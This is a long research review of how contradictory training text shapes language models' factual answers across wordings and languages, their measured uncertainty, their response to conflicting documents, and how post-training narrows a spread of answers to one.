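Later versions of ParaRel are even less suited to finding such a link. Fierro and Søgaard, like Hagström and colleagues, removed subjects with two different answers, such as the SNES-CD, a games console listed under both Sony and Nintendo. Removing them is sensible when a test needs one correct answer, but it also excludes some of the facts on which training documents are most likely to differ.

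Common misconceptions might show whether contradictory training data makes answers change with the wording, since both false and corrected versions circulate online. *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023) put 122 misconceptions about security and privacy to ChatGPT and Google's Bard in several wordings. On average, the models' responses were inconsistent for 44.7% of them. This rate can't be attributed to contradictions without the same measurement for uncontested facts, because the models might have been just as inconsistent on any technical question.

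Controlled experiments show that contradictory training data can make a model's answer depend on the wording of the question. Some of the models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false capitals switched between the false city and the true one depending on the form of the request. For ordinary pretraining, the closest evidence is Hossain and colleagues' finding that adding a date to a question can change which office-holder a model names. But adding a date also changes the question's meaning, so the two versions are not paraphrases.

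Researchers could test directly whether contradictions in training data make a model's answers change with the wording of the question. They could use a training collection such as that of *LMEnt*, which has 3.6 billion tokens and labels 400 million mentions of 7.3 million people, places and other entities. The labels would make it easier to find the passages about each fact and count how many support each version. They could then compare contested facts with uncontested ones that appear equally often and in equally varied wordings. If contradictions have this effect, answers about the contested facts should change more often between paraphrases, and the alternative answer should usually be the rival claim from the training text.

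## Answers that change with the language of the question

Translating a question rewords it, but the language also indicates which sources are relevant. Suppose English pages about Mira Halden name University A and French pages name University B. A model that used the language as a clue would answer differently in English and French. Answers can also change with the language even when no documents disagree.

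When a model answers from memory, its answer often changes with the language of the question. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked GLM-4.5-Air 383 difficult questions, mostly on local topics, in 12 languages. The model answered 9 of them correctly in every language, 172 in none, and 202 in only some. The differences are smaller on multiple-choice questions in widely used languages. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open models the same 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages. Average accuracy ranged from 45% in Dutch to 51% in English and French, compared with 25% for guessing.

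### Four causes of a different answer

Sources in different languages may disagree. Cappa and colleagues, for example, found different death rates for K2 in the Chinese and Italian Wikipedias. A model could contradict itself by repeating the Chinese figure in Chinese and the Italian figure in Italian.

The fact may be missing from the text in one language. The Japanese Wikipedia article on Shintaro Tsuji, the founder of Sanrio, records that he spoke against war in a 2020 interview on TV Tokyo. The English article lacked this information, so a model trained only on English text about him would have to guess which station aired the interview or decline to answer.

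The model may also fail to link a name across languages. If it learned about Mira Halden from English text, it may not recognise her when her name appears in Cyrillic in a Russian question.

Finally, a model's answers may vary more across repeated attempts in one language than in another. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash what year the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti began. Only the Hindi Wikipedia has an article about it. In Hindi, the model confidently gave the right year, 1992. In Hebrew, it was often wrong, but its answers over many attempts centred on 1992.

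### Conflicts and missing facts in the prompt

*Where's Waldo?* separates disagreement from missing facts by controlling which documents the model sees. Its benchmark, WALDO, contains 11,888 questions and pairs English with French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. The researchers looked for facts added since 2020 to Wikipedia articles in one of those five languages but still missing from the English article. A language model then wrote each question in both languages.

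The tested model always receives both articles. In the gap condition, only the non-English article contains the answer. In the conflict condition, the English article contains a false version that a language model has inserted, such as Nippon TV instead of TV Tokyo for Tsuji's interview. The articles stay the same while the language of the question changes. This table gives the percentage of GPT-5.5's answers that matched the original fact:

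| Language paired with English | Gap, asked in that language | Gap, asked in English | Conflict, asked in that language | Conflict, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100.0 | 96.2 | 81.5 | 20.4 |
| Chinese | 99.3 | 99.3 | 87.5 | 23.9 |
| Japanese | 98.7 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 25.0 |
| Korean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.0 | 17.0 |
| Bengali | 95.6 | 99.3 | 88.5 | 19.8 |

When the articles conflicted, GPT-5.5 usually followed the one in the language of the question. Across all eight models, the difference between the two languages averaged 55.7 percentage points. When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five closed models found it in the other article almost equally well whichever language the question was in. The scores of the three open models with 8 billion parameters differed between languages by 12.1 to 18.2 points.

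The preference also appeared when the researchers swapped the articles' roles, making the English one correct and the other false. When both articles contained the same fact, the difference mostly disappeared. Article length, article order, and whether the question concerned local culture did not reliably predict the preference.

*Where's Waldo?* also looked for attention heads that cause the preference. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the eight heads most strongly associated with it reduced the difference from 63.0 to 55.9 points, while disabling eight random heads reduced it to 59.4. Most of the preference evidently does not depend on those eight heads.

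These are inter-context conflicts, and no part of the benchmark measures memory alone. For each model, the researchers kept only questions about events after its training cut-off that it answered wrongly in both languages without the articles. This left 968 questions for GPT-5.5. The results show that the language of a question can determine which document a model follows, but they don't show whether the weights hold a separate version of a fact for each language. The models also had little opportunity to report the disagreement between documents, because the prompt asked for a single sentence citing the most relevant one.

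### Linking names across languages

To test whether models fail to connect names, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, used 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They asked 12 base models to recall each fact in every language, and separately to translate the names in it. For a fact about France's capital, the names are "France" and "Paris". For each pair of languages, they measured

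consistency = facts recalled correctly in both languages / facts recalled correctly in at least one

Language pairs in which a model translated the names well also had higher consistency. The correlation exceeded 0.7 for the name the question asks about. When a model could not translate either name in either direction, it recalled fewer than 10% of the facts correctly in both languages.

But translating the names was not enough. Llama 3.1 8B got at least one of the four translations right in 99% of cases, yet recalled only 60% of facts correctly in both languages. One correct translation out of four is a lenient standard, so some of the remaining failures may involve names. The correlation could also partly reflect how obscure some entities are, since a model that can't translate an entity's name may have learned little about it in any language.

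Liu and colleagues added English names to questions in other languages, so that a Japanese question about フランス became one about フランス (France). Consistency across languages rose from 0.74 to 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.39 to 0.55 in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English. The added name doesn't contain the answer, so the models must already have stored facts that they had failed to retrieve.

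Piratla and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemini 2.0 models, using questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Putting names from the original language into the translated questions recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy. However, a name's presence on web pages in a given language was a poor predictor of whether models could answer in that language. Models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh in almost every language, although the researchers found that place name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

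### Shared knowledge with uneven access

Studies of model internals also suggest that a model may contain the answer but have difficulty retrieving it in some languages. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, replaced the name in an English sentence with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages. They then compared the model's most probable continuations at each layer with those for the original sentence.

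In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the continuations became more similar across languages from the middle layers onward, then diverged at the last layer. This suggests that the model partly reaches a shared answer, then loses it when selecting the output. In the 1-billion-parameter version, similarity declined through the network for languages unlike English. Names in non-Latin scripts generally caused larger differences.

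The late drop may not always mean that the model has changed its answer. The comparison covers every token in the vocabulary, so "Paris" written in Latin letters and in Arabic script counts as two different continuations. Copying neuron activations from the all-English sentence made the small Llama model more consistent but did little for the large one. The evidence that a single bottleneck explains inconsistent answers is therefore limited.

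Bandarkar and colleagues used this inconsistency to look for the parts of a network that recall a fact. They studied two mixture-of-experts models, which replace the usual MLP in most or all layers with 128 small blocks called experts. A router chooses eight of them for each token. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that the model used more in languages where it answered correctly than in languages where it failed. They excluded experts that served many different questions and subtracted each language's average use.

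They then disabled the selected experts, about 20 out of 6,000, and asked the question again. The model stopped answering correctly in over 40% of cases. The languages in which it answers correctly therefore seem to share some of the experts that recall a fact, and the model may fail in another language because the router doesn't send the question to them. But the model still answered correctly in more than half of cases, so other experts could often supply the fact too. Some of the failures used for the comparison may also have been due to chance, because Bandarkar and colleagues found that answers varied more between runs in languages with less training text.

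### Noisier answers in one language

Piratla and colleagues propose that this extra variation explains most differences between languages. In their account, asking in a language other than the one in which a fact was documented can change the distribution of answers in one of two ways. The most likely answer may change, or it may stay the same but become less probable, as it would at a higher temperature. If asking about Halden in French only had the second effect, University A would remain the most likely answer, but University B would appear more often in samples than in English.

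Repeated sampling can show whether French answers are only noisier than English ones or whether the most likely answer differs between the languages. If the difference is only noise, the most common answer in a large sample should be the same in both languages; otherwise, the difference should become clearer as the sample grows. Piratla and colleagues drew up to ten responses per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Answers in different languages converged as the samples grew, and the researchers estimated that noise explained about 90% of cases on the single-article questions and 95% on a second benchmark.

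Lowering the temperature did not have the same effect. At the default temperature, Gemini's answers about Kreeda Bharti averaged 1991.7, close to the correct 1992, but at temperature zero it always answered 1986. Greedy decoding can therefore replace varied answers with the same wrong answer every time.

The 90% estimate does not rule out separate versions of contested facts in different languages. For each question, the researchers averaged the responses from all 11 other languages before comparing them with the original, so the average could hide a different answer in one language. More importantly, a fact documented in only one Wikipedia edition has no article in another edition to contradict it, so the benchmark largely excludes the cases in which contradictory sources would matter most.

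Piratla and colleagues ask whether factual inconsistencies between languages in the training text make models less certain in other languages, but they did not test this.

### An experiment with one version in each language

A search found no controlled experiment in which training documents in one language contradict those in another. *Double Trouble* (2026) comes closest in method, though it does not insert contradictory facts into the training data. It trains models with 310 million parameters on English and one of eight other languages, and compares them with English-only models trained on the same amount of English.

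Researchers could add 1,000 invented people to such a set-up, each described in 50 English and 50 French documents. For half of the people, the English documents would name one university and the French documents another. For the other half, all 100 documents would name the same university. Each person's name would be spelled the same in both languages, so if a model's answers differed between languages, its failure to link the names would be an unlikely explanation.

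A model that matched the overall frequencies would give each disputed university a probability of 0.5 in both languages. Under source-conditional answering, a model would favour the version given in the language of the question. Making the French documents a minority of 30 would show whether a French question can elicit an answer that does not appear under greedy decoding in English. If answers about the disputed people varied more than answers about the others, that would support the proposed link between contradiction and noise. Asking the model whether the sources agree could test whether it represents the disagreement explicitly.

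### Territorial disputes

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from questions on which countries disagree. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, an early test covering 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. One question is whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. In the paper's illustration, a model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic.

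For the 161 territories with one known controlling country, GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time when asked in the country's language and 63.2% of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages. The difference was larger for BLOOM, a 7.1-billion-parameter base model, which named the controlling country 71.6% and 36.9% of the time. For a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, the figures were 67.1% and 48.9%.

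The researchers used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the GPT-4 result. The answers moved towards the country whose language the question used, as one would expect if each country's language contained more text supporting that country's claim. However, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch did not count such claims in the training data. Some of the difference could also come from machine-translated place names or weaker recall in some languages.

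The role assigned to GPT-4 in the prompt also changed its answers. When the model was asked to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper, the two rates moved closer together, to 74.6% and 67.7%. When it was asked to answer as a citizen of the country whose language it was using, they moved apart, to 80.6% and 60.3%. GPT-4 could therefore name either country for some territories, and language was only one of the cues that influenced its choice.

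GPT-4 sometimes mentioned the dispute as well as naming a country, even though the prompt told it to be concise and choose one country. Asked about Crimea in Russian, it answered "Russia" but mentioned international recognition of Ukraine's claim. In Ukrainian, it answered "Ukraine" and noted that the annexation was illegal. For the Golan Heights, it answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, and mentioned international recognition of Syria's ownership in both. A test that scores only the chosen country misses these caveats.

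Tests on newer models still find differences between languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten prompts about Taiwan's status to 17 models in English and Traditional Chinese, and reports that 15 took inconsistent positions. GPT-5.2 was one of two that gave the answers the benchmark counts as correct in both languages. The 15 seem to include Qwen3 Max, which scored zero out of ten in both languages, so the figure is hard to interpret. Several Western models did worse in Chinese. The paper suggests that Chinese-language training data is the cause, but the scores alone can't establish that.

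The language of a question can also change the strength of a position without reversing it. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) scored answers about Russia and Ukraine, with more negative numbers meaning more support for Ukraine, and averaged the scores of the languages linked to each of 197 countries. The average was −70.49 for Ukraine. The Central African Republic had the most Russia-leaning average, −38.25, but the answers in its languages apparently also favoured Ukraine overall.

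A model's country of origin can also affect its answers. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that a Korean model strongly supported Korea's claim to the Dokdo islands, while a Japanese model was divided between the two sides. But in the dispute between China and Japan over the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, neither the Chinese nor the Japanese model favoured its own country. Developers in different countries differ in both the text they choose and how they later train their assistants, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

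## Contested facts in existing models: uncertainty and response to new documents

A model can give the same answer in every language and wording and still assign some probability to another answer. Researchers have looked for this uncertainty by sampling many answers to one question. They have also given models documents containing a different answer and checked whether the models adopted it. A model that gives University A a probability of 0.7 should give varied answers when sampled repeatedly about Mira Halden. It might also adopt a document's answer more easily than a model that gives University A a probability of 0.99.

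### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Ten sampled answers can differ in wording without differing in content. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ<sub>v</sub> p<sub>v</sub> log p<sub>v</sub>

where p<sub>v</sub> is the probability of group v. A second language model does the grouping, putting two answers together if each implies the other.

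Suppose ten samples about Halden contain "University A" four times, "She studied at University A" three times, "University B" twice and "Halden went to University B" once. If all four wordings counted separately, the entropy would be 1.28. Grouping them by meaning gives seven answers for University A and three for University B, which lowers the entropy to 0.61. If every sample named a different university, the entropy would be 2.30.

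### DynamicQA and its stand-ins for contradictory text

Marjanović and colleagues used semantic entropy on DynamicQA, a dataset that pairs real contested facts with documents about them. It has 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about temporal facts, which may change over time, and 694 about disputed facts, such as which ethnic group lactose intolerance most commonly affects.

The researchers could not readily count the competing versions of a fact in the models' training text, so they used edit histories. For temporal facts, they counted how often editors had changed the entry in Wikidata. They classed any fact with more than one edit as temporal, and the most-edited fact had 23. For disputed facts, they searched Wikipedia's controversial articles for reversions, where one editor changes a word and the next edit restores the old text. They discarded pairs of near-synonyms and changes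 by anonymous users, which were often vandalism. A language model then wrote the questions and people checked them. The checkers agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Neither count measures what was in a model's training data. A Wikidata edit may correct a spelling or replace one true name with another, and the old entry may never have appeared in any training document. In *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts had an edit count of two, the minimum for the group. Some questions are about a film's director, who rarely changes after the film's release.

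### Entropy on static, temporal and disputed facts

Marjanović and colleagues tested three post-trained models with 7 billion parameters each. They sampled ten answers per question, first without a document. Dey and colleagues later repeated the measurements with the same code. Each cell gives the original score, then the one from the repeat.

| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
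| Llama 2 | 17.71 / 15.16 | 17.35 / 17.31 | 18.97 / 17.94 |
| Mistral | 11.49 / 11.15 | 11.74 / 11.32 | 12.42 / 11.96 |
| Qwen2 | 10.43 / 10.39 | 11.09 / 11.04 | 10.40 / 10.31 |

According to the paper's abstract, models show more intra-memory conflict on temporal and disputed facts than on static ones. In the original scores, only Mistral shows more conflict on both. Compared with their scores on static facts, Llama 2 scored lower on temporal facts and Qwen2 scored slightly lower on disputed ones. Pham and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that models are more uncertain about disputed facts, which is true of two of the three models.

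The repeated scores fit the claim better, with five of the six comparisons now going in the predicted direction. But Dey and colleagues still saw no trend, and caution is warranted because Llama 2's score on static facts fell by 2.55 when they ran the same test again, more than any difference between groups in the original results. The disputed questions also come from a different source and ask about words taken from running text, so their answers may vary more for reasons unrelated to any dispute.

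The scores themselves are hard to interpret. Ten samples can form at most ten groups, so ordinary semantic entropy could not exceed 2.30. DynamicQA's formula instead averages the negative log-probabilities of the groups:

score = −(1/V) Σ<sub>v</sub> log p(g<sub>v</sub>)

Here V is the number of groups, and p(g<sub>v</sub>) is the sum of the probabilities of the exact token sequences sampled for group v. Any particular sentence is improbable, even if its meaning is likely. A score of 17 means a typical group probability of about four in 100 million, so much of the score must come from the wording and length of the answers.

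The formula also gives every group equal weight, so a rare answer can raise the score more than an even split between two answers. If University A had a probability of 0.99 and University B 0.01, a set of samples that included both would score 2.31, while an even split would score 0.69.

### Ignorance and conflict in the same number

Even a perfect measure of spread would not show why a model's answers vary. Most of DynamicQA's static and temporal questions concern obscure subjects, and the models usually lacked the knowledge to answer them. Dey and colleagues corrected an error in the original code, which had compared answers given without a document to the false substitute as well as the true answer. After the correction, accuracy without a document was 17% to 23% on static facts and 12% to 18% on temporal ones, so much of the measured uncertainty probably came from guessing.

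Marjanović and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own data. They had expected models to be uncertain about obscure subjects because of a lack of information, and about frequently edited facts because of competing information. Semantic entropy did not reliably indicate either kind of uncertainty. They suggest that it also reflects other effects of training, such as associations between words that often appear together.

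A model may split its probability evenly between Halden's universities because the documents disagree or because it lacks information. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any set of output probabilities, there is one possible true distribution for which the model's error, measured by KL divergence, is zero and another for which it is at least log K, where K is the number of possible answers. No calculation based on the output probabilities alone can tell the two cases apart.

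When a question has exactly one answer, the ambiguity mostly disappears. High entropy then guarantees that the model has given the right answer a low probability, which explains why semantic entropy works well on ordinary quiz questions. To test questions with several answers, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true proportions by counting how often each answer appeared in text with the question's subject. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 such appearances for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives proportions of 67% and 33%. On such questions, existing uncertainty measures did little better than chance at identifying where a model was wrong.

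These counts provide the kind of ratio that DynamicQA lacks. But Elsa and Anna are both correct answers, so the text does not contradict itself. Two names can also appear together without any sentence stating the fact. A comparable dataset for contested facts would have to count the documents that assert each rival answer.

Newer models seem to have the same problem. Goloburda and colleagues tested models including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy was among the methods that did worse on questions with several acceptable answers, with its average score falling from 0.589 to 0.429. Vague questions caused the opposite error. The models almost never asked what the user meant. They picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so they appeared less uncertain than when they gave wrong answers to clear questions. If a model treats a contested fact the same way, its entropy could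 be low despite the disagreement.

### Following a document

DynamicQA's second test measures how models respond to a document. For each static or temporal fact, the researchers used a Wikipedia passage with the original answer and a copy that replaced the answer with a similar name. For each disputed fact, they used both versions from the reverted edit. They called a model persuaded if it gave the document's answer only after seeing the document.

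| Model | Persuaded, static | Persuaded, temporal | Persuaded, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

This pattern is much more regular than the one for entropy. All three models adopted the document's answer most often for static facts, and Dey and colleagues found that three newer Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, also did so more often for static facts than for temporal ones. Marjanović and colleagues concluded that conflicting knowledge makes facts harder to update. If so, adding retrieved documents to the prompt would be least effective for facts that change often.

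However, very little of the difference comes from models keeping their first answer. The researchers called a model stubborn if it gave the same answer with and without a document that contradicted it. For Llama 2, the persuaded share was 17.5 percentage points lower for temporal facts than for static ones, but the stubborn share was only 3.2 points higher (9.4% compared with 6.2%). In most of the remaining cases, the model must have switched to a third answer or already agreed with the document. The passages about temporal facts may have been harder to extract an answer from.

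The researchers also measured how far a document shifted the model's output. They sampled answers with and without the document, grouped each set by meaning, and averaged the KL divergence between the groups' token probabilities. For temporal facts in Llama 2, this persuasion score had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits, 0.10 with the subject's popularity and 0.003 with semantic entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty before it sees the document. Frequently edited facts therefore tended to be somewhat harder to shift, while the model's initial uncertainty was almost unrelated to the size of the shift. In the other two models, semantic entropy sometimes correlated more strongly with persuasion, but the correlation was positive in some cases and negative in others.

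A correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote text that presents DynamicQA, describes the number of edits as the best indicator, consistently negative across models and stronger than popularity. In regressions that held the other factors constant, the number of edits had a negative effect in all three models, but in Mistral the popularity of the answer had a slightly larger effect.

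These results also don't show whether a model stores several versions of a fact, because the false document about a temporal fact contained a similar name chosen by software rather than an older answer the model might have learned. For Halden, the equivalent test would give a document naming University C to a model that had read about Universities A and B. This can show how easily the model accepts a new answer, but not whether University B is still available in the weights.

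### MuLan's opposite result

*MuLan* predicted that changing facts would be easier to update, and its results mostly supported this. It classified facts by the type of relation instead of by edits, so a person's head coach counts as changeable and their place of birth does not. It also included a control group of stable facts with several correct answers at once, such as the countries that border Chile. Training data contains varied answers to these questions too, but the answers don't contradict each other.

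The models were least confident about the changing facts. In the base version of Llama 2, the first token of the answer had an average probability of 0.55 for stable facts with one answer, 0.41 for stable facts with several, and 0.28 for changing facts. The drop from 0.41 to 0.28 suggests that having several answers in the training text does not fully explain the low confidence. But the subjects of the changing facts were also less well known, with articles in an average of 65 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 87 and 103 for the other two groups. Some of the lower confidence may therefore again be due to ignorance.

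The update test used facts that each model answered correctly and with high confidence. Each prompt began with "Imagine that" and a false version of the fact, and the model then had to complete the original statement. Five of the six models adopted the false version more often for changing facts than for stable facts with one answer. In the base version of Llama 2, the rates were 72.5% for changing facts and 56.6% for stable ones. The original LLaMA was the exception, at 58.8% and 71.8%. The higher rate for changing facts mostly remained when the comparison covered only the best-known subjects.

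To find out why the two studies disagreed, Dey and colleagues applied each study's test to the other's facts. They rewrote questions as statements and statements as questions, and had a language model write Wikipedia-style passages for MuLan's facts. The results for Llama 2 Chat were:

| Facts | Test | Stable facts updated | Changing facts updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicQA | DynamicQA's | 72.5% | 57.7% |
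| DynamicQA | MuLan's | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| MuLan | DynamicQA's | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| MuLan | MuLan's | 38.7% | 52.4% |

In both tests, DynamicQA's temporal facts were harder to update and MuLan's changing facts were easier, so the direction depends on the choice of facts. This difference was less clear in other models. Under MuLan's test, the base version of Llama 2 updated DynamicQA's two groups of facts about equally often. Among the Gemma 3 models, only the 4-billion-parameter model showed MuLan's pattern, while the smaller and larger models showed almost no difference between stable and changing facts.

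MuLan's categories probably capture real change better, because a football team has different coaches over time, while more than half of DynamicQA's temporal facts barely passed the threshold for edits. This difference weakens the claim that contradictions in training text make a model less likely to adopt a document's answer. It doesn't establish the reverse, since neither study counted how often each answer appeared in the training text. Dey and colleagues consider it an open question whether documents reliably resolve conflicts about changing facts.

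### Plausible documents and newer models

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested five open models and GPT-5.2 on questions for which real sources support more than one answer. The study first identified the answer each model favoured, counting it only if the model chose it under several wordings and rejected the alternative. One question was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributed them to a boulder thrown up by an impact, a plausible contradicting passage would attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

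GPT-5.2 could not fully set aside either the passage or its own knowledge when told to. In one task, the researchers told the models to ignore the passage and answer a multiple-choice question from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it, and 33.7% when a plausible one did. In another task, they told the models to rely only on the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when an implausible passage contradicted its original answer than when the passage agreed with it.

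GPT-5.2 had passed a consistency test on all of these questions, yet a single credible passage usually changed its answer. The model may have already learned the rival answer during training, with the passage only making that answer more probable. Or a plausible answer may be enough to change the model's response even if the model never saw that answer in training. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test plausible answers that never appeared in the training text.

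### How 1% of contradictions changes trust in the prompt

Studying existing models can't establish how contradictions in training data affect a model's use of documents, because nobody controlled the contradictions. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university and major.

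When each biography appeared only once per document, the models memorised the facts but never learned to use information in a prompt. The researchers then put two differently worded biographies of the same person in each document, mixed with those of two other people. At the second biography, a model could predict the person's university either by recalling it or by copying it from the first biography. These models learned to do both, but when a prompt contradicted their memory, they followed the prompt, even for facts they had memorised almost perfectly.

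Next, the researchers replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in the first biographies with random ones and left the second biographies unchanged. Early in training, the models still followed the prompt. As their recall improved, they began to favour memory, even with only 1% of the values altered.

This happens because the altered values limit how well copying can work. If 1% of first mentions are wrong, copying the first mention predicts the second correctly at most 99% of the time. A model that has memorised the fact can do better. By the end of training, the models gave the correct values an average probability of 0.997, so memory had become more reliable than copying.

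This change had a serious side effect. The models also became worse at answering questions about people they had never read about, even when the prompt contained the answer. At the end of training, their accuracy on such questions was:

| Altered first mentions | All people equally frequent | A few people very frequent, most rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

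In the second column of results, the number of times each person appeared followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common person appears a tenth as often as the most common. With this imbalance, the models kept their ability to use a prompt because they could not memorise the rare people well. The only good way to predict a rare person's second biography was to copy from the first, so training kept reinforcing the copying mechanism. When everyone appeared equally often, the models eventually memorised them all and hardly needed to copy. Their attention shifted from the answer in the prompt to the person's name, even when the name was new to them.

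When people appeared with uneven frequency in the training data and 1% of values were altered, the models tended to resolve conflicts by answering from memory for people who appeared often and from the prompt for those who appeared rarely. Uneven frequency alone did not have this effect. For the most frequent people, models gave the remembered answer in 97.0% of conflicts when trained with 1% of values altered, but in only 19.5% when trained with none altered.

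These contradictions barely changed the models' uncertainty about individual facts. When 1% of values were altered, the average probability of the correct value fell from 0.998 to 0.997, and the entropy rose from 0.011 to 0.016. The models had learned how much to rely on earlier statements in general without becoming noticeably less sure of any particular university, which may help explain why entropy and persuasion were unrelated in DynamicQA. However, the altered values were rare and random. If 30% of the documents about Halden named University B, training would give a model far more reason to keep it as a second answer.

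### Checks on larger models

Kim and colleagues found a similar sequence in checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo. Both models followed the prompt early in pretraining and relied more on memory later. At the end of pretraining, when the prompt contradicted the capital Pythia 6.9B had memorized, the model gave the memorized answer 86.8% of the time and the prompt's answer 5.3% of the time. After instruction tuning, the figures were 18.3% and 77.7%. DynamicQA tested only post-trained models, so its persuasion rates may reflect post-training as much as any contradictions in the pretraining text.

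Post-training can make a model more or less likely to answer from memory when the prompt contradicts it. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on prompts containing false statements about capitals, companies, authors and other subjects. On average, post-training reduced the use of remembered answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 models but increased it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3.

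They also tested whether models rely more on memory for frequently mentioned countries, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest. Of the 31 models, 17 did, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3 14B and 32B. These models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, which may be enough to store even the less common capitals firmly. The frequency estimates, taken from general text collections, may also be wrong for Qwen3's private training data.

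The form of the question could matter more than either factor. For Qwen3 14B, the share of remembered answers differed by up to 95 percentage points between question templates. These templates included a direct question and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". DynamicQA used only one template for each type of static or temporal fact, so different wording might have produced very different rates of persuasion.

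## How assistant training narrows a spread of answers to one

Post-training may narrow the spread of answers a model learned in pretraining. Suppose a base model gives University A a probability of 0.7 and University B 0.3. With greedy decoding, the model would always answer University A, but the underlying probabilities would stay the same. Post-training changes the probabilities themselves, and could make University B too unlikely to appear even in a large set of samples.

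Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce sample answers, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, trained on people's ratings, scores the answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on problems whose answers software can check, mostly in mathematics and code.

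### Why rewards concentrate probability

Suppose that 70% of raters approve when an assistant names University A, 30% approve when it names University B, and the reward equals the approval rate. A model that names University A with probability q earns an average reward of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, whereas the next-token loss is lowest at q = 0.7. Even a slightly higher reward for one answer therefore favours giving that answer every time.

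Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the base model, equal to the KL divergence between the two models multiplied by a number β. An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result:

new probability ∝ base probability × e<sup>reward/β</sup>

In the example, University A's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.945 when β is 0.2, and to 0.992 when β is 0.1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward causes this narrowing, and that the penalty only opposes it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, likewise show that when the penalty is weak, the target distribution is itself concentrated.

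If both answers earned the same reward, the formula would leave the split at 0.7 and 0.3. But raters may favor one of two equally good answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the lost variety to annotators' preference for familiar text. If that preference added β times the logarithm of the base probability to an otherwise equal reward, training would square and renormalize the base probabilities, raising University A from 0.7 to 0.84. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect without changing the weights.

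Reward training tends to leave one answer, though not necessarily the most frequent one in the documents. If the raters had checked the university registry and the approval rates had been reversed, University B, the minority answer, would have ended up with a probability of 0.96 at β = 0.1.

### Stating the odds and following them

In an early test, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) described someone drawing a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones (*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*). GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure was just over 50%. A rule that always gave 70% to the more numerous colour did better on the marble problems than all 12 post-trained models tested.

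In the eight open models that had a base version, entropy on the study's three sets of problems was lower after post-training by an average of 0.50, 0.36 and 1.19 bits. The comparison is imperfect because the base models gave the two colours only 30% to 54% of their probability.

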